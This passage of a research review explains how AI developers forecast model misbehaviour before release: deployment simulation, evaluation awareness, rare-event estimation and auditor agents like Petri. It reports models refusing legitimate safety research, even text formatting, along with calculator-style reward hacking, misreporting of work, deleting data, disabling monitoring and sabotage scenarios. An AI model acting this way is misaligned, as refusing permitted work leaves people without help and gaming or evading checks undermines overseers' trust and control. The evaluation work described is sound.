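where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of replies flagged among N real ones. The score is lower when the forecast made the observed count more probable. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the team reversed the sign of each category's difference in every possible combination. In 66% of these combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it had in reality (p = 0.66). The study therefore gives no support to the hypothesis that simulation beats the no-change forecast overall.

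Some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how mixed the results were:

| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 (the no-change forecast) | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 |
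| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, while a developer relying on the old rates would have missed it. The old rates were a better guide to fabricated facts, which became more common even though the simulation had predicted a large fall.

Williams and colleagues explain the overall result by noting that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 misbehaved about equally often in many categories, while the simulation had a fixed bias that hurt it most where little had changed. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This supports their explanation, but the no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in categories selected for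 changing that much.

The simulation's estimates were more accurate than those from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Before the team corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates, the simulation had been more accurate in eight of nine (p = 0.006). The team made the correction after seeing the results, so it does not count the final result as a confirmed prediction.

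### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. OpenAI first saw calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

Calculator hacking was also the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the study. The team's automated audit later found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. The old conversations only had to contain questions that prompted the new model to show the behaviour, not examples of it. Williams and colleagues call this result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, since it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

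For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team had calculated that it could rule out any new kind that occurred at a rate above about 0.003%, or an average of 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

The study's worst forecast was for GPT-5.4's calculator hacking. The rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2, but the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, which would have meant the problem had almost disappeared. Without this category, the simulation's total score would have almost matched the no-change forecast's.

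To find out what had gone wrong, the team also ran a simulation that nobody could have run before release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own deployment. If r(X → Y) is the rate in a simulation and r(X) the rate in real use, the error in the forecast splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket compares different prefixes with the same model and simulated environment, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to conversations from the same deployment, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. The two can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

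The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference, which it has since fixed, between the software it used to generate simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. A behaviour that consists of misusing a tool may well be sensitive to such differences.

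This is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what customers will ask. But the team measured the small effect of old prefixes between two versions of one product only a few months apart. In the typical category, rates also varied more during one model's deployment than between neighbouring deployments, though OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. The team concluded that it should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

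OpenAI has used the method for later releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked its simulator by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests only the simulated environment. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them, so the fifth step of the procedure was missing for that release.

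### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Tasks in which agents act on files and networks are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. The developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on the live systems instead, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

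Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, using tasks for which they could recover the complete state of the code. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.5 then carried out the tasks that GPT-5.4 had originally done.

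To measure realism, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and both used the same underlying model, so a different judge might notice more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, a judge based on that model chose the simulated version 42% of the time.

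Some evidence also suggests that these simulations forecast real changes. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that it would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in internal coding work. A reasonable user would not expect such actions and would strongly object to them; examples include deleting cloud data without asking and switching off a monitoring system. When employees used the model, OpenAI's monitors recorded an increase similar in size to the forecast. But some of the prefixes came from employees' work with a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on conversations with its predecessor.

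For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misalignment in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It flagged no behaviour by either model as part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor never misses such behaviour, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound for each model of about one case per 18,000 tasks of this kind.

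The tool simulator is likely to be least reliable when a new model does something unusual. It can copy the recorded result if the model runs the same command as its predecessor, but the original session is much less helpful if the model acts very differently, and the simulator then has to rely on its other sources or guess. Yet a developer may be especially interested in this new behaviour, because it could include misconduct that the old model was unwilling or unable to attempt.

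### Whether the model can tell

Williams and colleagues checked whether simulated conversations look like tests to a model. The copy of GPT-5.2 that had recognised nearly all traditional tests classed 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests.

They also looked at GPT-5.2's chain of thought. Statements that someone was evaluating the model's alignment appeared in 0.007% of simulated conversations, 0.018% of real ones, and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. Metagaming, or reasoning about how it is being graded or overseen rather than about the task, occurred in 0.076% of simulated conversations, 0.12% of real ones, and 62% to 76% of the two groups of alignment tests.

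In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. A new model would normally continue conversations containing an older model's replies, and might detect that they differ from what it would write. The experiment did not test for this. It also covered only chat, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 several times.

Later figures are less reassuring. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in 2.8% of cases and in GPT-6 Astra's in 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so differences between them may explain part of the gap. OpenAI gives more weight to its realism test, in which the judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also found nearly identical rates of metagaming in simulation and real use.

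When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference therefore doesn't seem to depend on awareness the models expressed, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The close match for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for the newest models.

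### A replication with public conversations

Outside researchers can't normally use a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the study with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

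Predictions from WildChat had an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside evaluators would usually have to grade responses without seeing the chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

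*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study, added two older models. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real use, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. Even the old public conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen after its release. The people who wrote the prompts had never used GPT-5.1, so its new failure evidently did not depend on new kinds of request.

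The forecasts were much worse for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little tool use and few longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting.

### Rare failures, new powers and unfamiliar conditions

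Simulation is still limited by sample size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of one million would probably miss. At a billion conversations a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times a day. OpenAI says the rarest failures its experiments can practically measure occur about once in 200,000 messages. Evaluators can measure rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but they still need prefixes that can lead to the failure.

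Old prefixes may not do this when a model gains a new power, such as the coding assistant's permission to change live systems. A developer could add the permission to the simulated environment, but most of the recorded requests would give the assistant no reason to use it. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to step changes in what a model can do.

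Their forecasts succeeded under favourable conditions. The models came from one company and one series, people used them in the same product, and each release followed the last within months. In the notation of the previous section, P and Q were close, and the study tested whether an average over P predicts an average over Q. It could not test the model's behaviour on inputs that neither distribution contained. More successful forecasts between similar releases would make the next one more credible, but they would add little evidence about how a model behaves during an outage, with a new permission or when facing an attacker.

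WildChat is a better test of unfamiliar conditions, because its conversations are two to three years older than the deployments they were used to forecast. The forecasts became only moderately worse for ordinary chat, but they often failed for agent-like behaviour. This suggests that the age of the inputs matters less than whether they include the relevant kind of activity. That is a reason to trust simulation when people's requests change gradually, and to distrust it when a model starts doing a different kind of work.

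Another result suggests that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations might reveal something about its behaviour in unusual ones. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to oversight. For the 11 models scored by both methods, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

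The two tests may agree because models that behave well in everyday use also tend to behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that common faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse, may account for much of a model's overall Petri score, so that both tests largely measure the same failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri scores for only the most serious kinds of misconduct would help to decide.

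## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Deployment simulation can miss the rarest failures, but evaluators can still estimate how often they would occur. They can measure how likely the model was to fail on each input, not just whether its reply passed, and extrapolate the pattern to larger numbers of inputs. They can also make failures artificially common, count them, and then correct for the increase.

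### Near misses in a clean test

A model's replies to the same request vary, so each input has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour.

Suppose two versions of the coding assistant each handle the same 1,000 typical requests once, without misconduct. For version A, no request has an elicitation probability above one in a billion. For version B, 20 of the requests have a probability of one in 1,000. B had a 98% chance of passing despite these requests, and its test record is identical to A's. But over a million similar requests, B would misbehave about 20 times, while A would almost certainly not misbehave at all. Evaluators could detect this difference by measuring elicitation probabilities.

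Such near misses are common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the least prone to harmful answers of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

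Estimating a small probability by sampling takes many samples. If evaluators care about one particular text, they can calculate its probability directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens gives the chance that the model produces exactly that text. This takes a single pass through the model, even if the chance is one in a trillion.

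### Extending the line of worst inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to forecast how bad the worst input in a large deployment will be. They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37.

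The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum follows one of three families of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual draws. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family. Their loose argument is that drawing more inputs and keeping the worst is a kind of optimisation, and that the logarithm of a model's training loss is known to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the computing effort increases. A better reason for the assumption is that their line fitted the data.

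For this family, the share S of inputs that score above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is high enough, so

ln S = aψ + b,

with a negative. To find a and b, the team takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line to them by least squares. In a test of m inputs, the usual estimate of S for the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1).

Let ψₙ be the score that one input in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n inputs. Setting S to 1/n gives ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b. Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, the forecast is

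ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The published formula has ln n − b here, which is a slip in the sign. Undoing the definition of the score then gives the forecast probability pₙ:

−ln pₙ = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. If we write pₙ as a power of ten, the size of the exponent shrinks by that factor too.

Suppose the worst request in 100 makes the coding assistant misbehave with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third per tenfold increase:

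| Number of requests | Exponent | Probability for the worst request |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no misconduct, yet could forecast that at least one of the next 100,000 requests will cause misconduct in about 1 of every 60 attempts. In this example, a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be over 99%, so the sign needs correcting before the formula is used.

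A developer may care more about the chance of at least one failure. If input i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each input once, this chance is 1 minus the product of the (1 − pᵢ). It can be high even when every pᵢ is low. For example, if each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 probability of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance by drawing the pᵢ from the test results and, for the extreme values, from the fitted line.

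### How accurate the forecasts were

For misuse, the team had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would reply with one particular harmful sentence, then divided the requests into small test sets and large deployment sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

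Over a wider range of set sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The remaining forecasts must therefore have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a huge relative error made no practical difference, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

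Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst request in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they falsely reassure developers. The bell curve depends mostly on ordinary requests, which may reveal little about the worst ones.

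The exact-sentence measure is artificial because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. So in a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted the replies containing a key term. Forecasts for the worst request were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test request had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment request did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

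The team also tried inputs that were not attacks. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for ordinary jobs, such as medical or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error for the worst instructions was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does with real tools.

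Jones and colleagues needed the true answers to check their forecasts, so they kept these deployments no larger than a big test, at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. Nobody has checked whether the line on the logarithmic graph stays straight out to billions of requests.

### When the test misses a kind of input

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution (P = Q in the earlier notation) and that only the number of inputs changes. Their method therefore does not account for a new permission or for attackers who adapt their requests to the model. Even a small difference between the distributions can matter a great deal, because the forecast concerns the most extreme inputs, and distributions that are nearly identical overall can differ greatly at their extremes.

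*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) finds that even when the assumption holds, the method usually predicts too much risk, which is the safer direction. If the test happens to miss a rare kind of input on which the model often fails, that offsets the bias and can make the forecast too low.

The usual bias comes from how the method plots the scores. It plots the highest of 1,000 test scores as if one input in 1,001 exceeded it. The true share varies from test to test, and its average on the logarithmic scale is about one in 1,800. This error is much smaller for the tenth-highest score. The fitted line therefore makes high scores look more common than they are, so the forecast tends to be too high.

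A kind of input that the test misses can outweigh this. Suppose that one request in 20,000 comes from an engineer in the middle of an outage, and that the assistant misbehaves on half of its attempts at such a request. Even if the test is a fair sample of 1,000 requests, there is about a 95% chance that it contains none of this kind, in which case its ten highest scores all come from calmer work. But 100,000 requests contain five of them on average, and the true worst case is 50%, about 30 times the earlier forecast of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 requests.

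*Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the original work, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how the method could fail, though Anthropic may not have intended this. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which can't be predicted from shallow readings.

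This happens with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the current version of the same paper, took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They had divided the prompts at random, so both groups came from the same distribution, and the second was only eight times as large as the first. This result is a good reason not to assume that accuracy on machine-written requests carries over to what people type, though it doesn't contradict the 86% for misuse, which came from different prompts and a different measure.

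Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide a training set into a small test group and a large deployment group, forecast the model's behaviour on the deployment group from its behaviour on the test group, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. They tried this on a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. Particularly effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained some. Training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely.

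A model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. The training needs examples of the dangerous kind of input, so it can't help with a kind that nobody has thought of. If a model shows no trace of its fault outside a trigger set, the impossibility result for black-box testing also applies to elicitation probabilities, because there are no near misses to measure.

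### Making failures common and correcting for it

Another approach is importance sampling. Evaluators draw samples from an altered distribution in which failures are common, and weight each sample by its original probability divided by its altered probability. They then estimate the original failure rate by averaging the weights over all samples, counting non-failures as zero.

Suppose that in response to one request, the coding assistant deletes a folder with probability 9 in 100,000 and leaks a password with probability 1 in 100,000. Evaluators alter the model so that it deletes the folder 30% of the time and leaks the password 20% of the time. In 1,000 replies from the altered model, they see about 300 deletions and 200 leaks. They give each deletion a weight of 0.00009/0.3 = 0.0003 and each leak a weight of 0.00001/0.2 = 0.00005. The weights add up to 300 × 0.0003 + 200 × 0.00005 = 0.1,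 and dividing by 1,000 replies gives 0.0001, the original model's failure rate. If they had drawn 1,000 replies from the original model, they would have had a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

The method works badly if the altered model rarely produces a failure that the original is prone to. Suppose the altered model deletes the folder only once in a million replies. About 999 runs in 1,000 will then contain only leaks, and their estimates will be ten times too low. The remaining run will contain a deletion with a weight of 90, and its estimate will be about 900 times too high. The average over all runs is still right, but that doesn't help someone who can do only one run.

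Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced much of this work in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied rare failures partly because a change in the inputs can make them much more likely. They estimated how often a small language model would produce a particular token on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the token, with methods that fit a probability distribution to the model's internal scores for each token and extrapolate. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than ordinary sampling.

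One way to extrapolate from a model's internals is to split each recorded activation into two parts and recombine parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, points out that the resulting estimates can be biased. Recombining is valid only if the two parts are independent, but the mathematical preparation guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

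Evaluators can also apply the idea to ordinary inputs by stratified sampling, dividing the inputs into groups and sampling the risky groups more heavily. Suppose 1% of the coding assistant's requests involve a live database, and the assistant misbehaves on one in 10,000 of these. A random sample of 100,000 requests contains about 1,000 database requests and will probably show no failure. If the developer instead tests 50,000 database requests and 50,000 others, about five failures should appear among the database requests. Because database requests are 1% of the total, that rate adds one failure per million requests overall. If no failures appear in the other group, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 60 per million there. Stratified sampling is therefore much better at measuring a danger the developer already suspects than at ruling out others.

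*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the search for risky groups. Its method starts with a small number of test questions, learns which regions of the input space produce errors, and concentrates later questions there. For models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of questions, it estimates the failure rate with a standard error of about 1% of that rate. Uniform random sampling would need about 100 million questions to reach this precision at the 0.01% rate. The method needs far fewer only when failures occur in recognisable clusters.

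### Estimating the risk of a single request

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a fixed request. They sampled from a model steered towards unsafe replies by adding a vector to its internal activations. Too much steering produces replies the original model would almost never write, which makes the importance weights erratic. The team therefore blended the steered model with the original, or steered only the beginning of a reply, and chose the settings that gave the most stable estimates on a tenth of the requests.

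To check the method, they compared estimates from 1,000 steered replies with a direct count from 10,000 ordinary ones. The two generally agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure. But the team had to leave out requests for which the direct count found no harmful reply. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting failures in 10,000 replies.

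They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated risk. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in 7 million to one in 700. An evaluator who tests only one version of a request may therefore misjudge its risk by several orders of magnitude, even with a perfect estimate for that version.

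Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split meant that most requests in one group had close paraphrases in the other.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model, but they blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model, using the observation that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. On the small model Qwen 3 4B, their method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling and did better than importance sampling. However, they measured how well the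 method separates requests that produce at least one harmful reply in 100,000 from those that produce none, and a method could do this well and still get the probabilities wrong. The straight line is only an observation, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

Steering requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous. This hardly matters when the failure is an offensive word, but a developer would want to isolate an agent with working tools very well before making it more willing to do harm.

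### Reaching rare failures in steps

Evaluators can estimate the probability of a rare failure without building an unsafe model by measuring a series of more common events that lead up to it. If one reply in ten is somewhat bad, one in ten of those is worse, and one in ten of those is a real failure, then the failure has a probability of one in 1,000. Evaluators only have to measure a probability of one in ten at each step.

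*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study replies that run on for thousands of tokens or repeat themselves endlessly. The method, RareTrap, sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies, which sets a cut-off for length. It makes small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brings the reply below the cut-off, until it has 1,000 prompts again, and then repeats the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the successive cut-offs were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the prompts in the last group led to replies of at least 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability that a random prompt leads to a reply that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 0.023%. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts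 would on average have produced fewer than one such reply.

RareTrap needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Across 12 models, it took between 200 and 3,700 queries per estimate. Eshra and colleagues checked four of the estimates against direct sampling, and in each case the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered.

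It is hard to know what RareTrap's probabilities refer to. Its prompts are made by picking random points in a mathematical space and converting them into tokens from a smaller model's vocabulary, and no customer would write them. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing the smaller model with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common measure for comparing models, not as failure rates in real use.

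*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single reply. The method pauses many replies partway through, groups them by where they seem to be heading, and continues about the same number from each group. If a group holds 1% of the probability, its replies share a total weight of 1%, however many copies the method makes. This is stratified sampling applied to partly written replies. The estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, but a poor choice makes it erratic.

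In one experiment, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about 12 times in a million. With the better ways of grouping, estimates from 14,336 replies, averaged over 40 runs, came within about 4% of this figure. A single run was much less reliable, since the standard deviation was larger than the probability. The best version of the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. It did better than Angell and colleagues' method in tests on larger models, but the probabilities there were between 0.25% and 4%, high enough for evaluators to have measured directly.

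The method has a clearer advantage when evaluators later widen their definition of failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for what counted as toxic and reused their old samples. For the widest definition, their errors were between 1% and 14%. The error was 58% for the method of Angell and colleagues, whose altered model had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure. Developers often revise what they count as misconduct, so reusing samples could help them avoid much repeated testing.

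The lowest probabilities come from Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, using a technique from the physics of molecules. They studied how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects it by a rule that favours hard-to-read text. It then combines samples made with different strengths of this bias and reweights them to recover the original probabilities. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generated texts were enough to study events that occur about once in a hundred trillion.

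Nobody can check such a figure by direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues looked instead at how much their estimates varied between independent runs and how much the estimates changed when each run was twice as long. Some of the most extreme estimates changed considerably, and the team thinks these are probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude. Many of the hardest texts in the samples repeated a single syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned them surprisingly high probabilities. Each set of estimates took roughly a billion tokens and covered only stories with the same opening words.

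A developer could combine several of these methods to estimate how often outages cause the coding assistant to misbehave. Evaluators could write 50 different outage requests and use importance sampling to estimate the assistant's average failure rate on them. If that rate is one in 1,000, and company records show that one request in a million is of this kind, outages contribute about one failure per billion requests. For a newly granted permission, the evaluators could still estimate the failure rate, but they would have no records of how common the relevant requests are. With an attacker, how common a request is depends on its failure rate, because the attacker will send a wording that works once in 700 attempts rather than one that works once in 7 million.

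## Searching for failures that ordinary use does not show

Someone still has to think of the outage requests before evaluators can measure how the coding assistant handles them. Developers increasingly leave this to an auditor agent, a second AI model that generates a situation, checks how the tested model responds, and changes the situation to make misconduct more likely. As with other adversarial tests, eliciting misconduct shows that the failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does.

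If an auditor invents 200 situations for the coding assistant and gets it to delete data in 30 of them, the 15% rate depends as much on the search as on the assistant. A more skilful auditor would have got a higher rate. Retries also raise it. If each attempt at a scenario has a 2% chance of causing misconduct, an auditor that makes ten attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success. Importance sampling can't correct for this, because nobody knows how often customers would get into a situation that an auditor made up. The rule of three doesn't apply when a search finds nothing, because the auditor's situations are not a random sample of customer use.

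### How an auditor model works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) starts with a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of what the auditor should try. One seed describes a hospital AI system that reads patient files and comes across a memo about administrators' plan to shut down any system that favours expensive treatments. The system can also switch off the software that oversees it, and the auditor has to see whether it does.

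The auditor writes the standing instructions for the model under test, defines its tools, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call. When the model opens a patient's file, for example, the auditor writes its contents. The auditor reads each response before choosing its next step. If an approach fails, it can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another, and the model under test has no record of the abandoned attempt. A judge model then scores the transcripts on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

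Some early auditors asked leading questions or gave up after one refusal. Others pushed the model into behaviour that matters only if it arises without pressure. In scenarios about whistleblowing, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know. This tested whether the model would respond to a hint, but Anthropic wanted to know what it would do on its own initiative.

In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 25 combinations and 2,775 scores for each model under test. The conversations produced deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with human misuse. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many seeds are not designed to elicit a given behaviour. Differences between models on the same seeds are more informative.

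### What the searches have found

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used Petri to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company, to test whether it would sabotage research meant to make AI models safer. To make the simulation convincing, they reconstructed Claude Code's tools and way of working from the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers. They varied the purpose of the research, the work involved, whether the research would change the agent itself, and whether a user was present. In one combination, the agent has to write training data that will make a model with its own name less inclined to preserve itself.

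The team tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. A grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. The team read some of the flagged runs and judged all of those to be false alarms. In most of them, the model had given reasonable grounds for a second-best choice.

The search did find a different behaviour. Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the safety research, arguing for instance that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they think it appropriate. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, when the team asked it to help format some text describing the scenarios.

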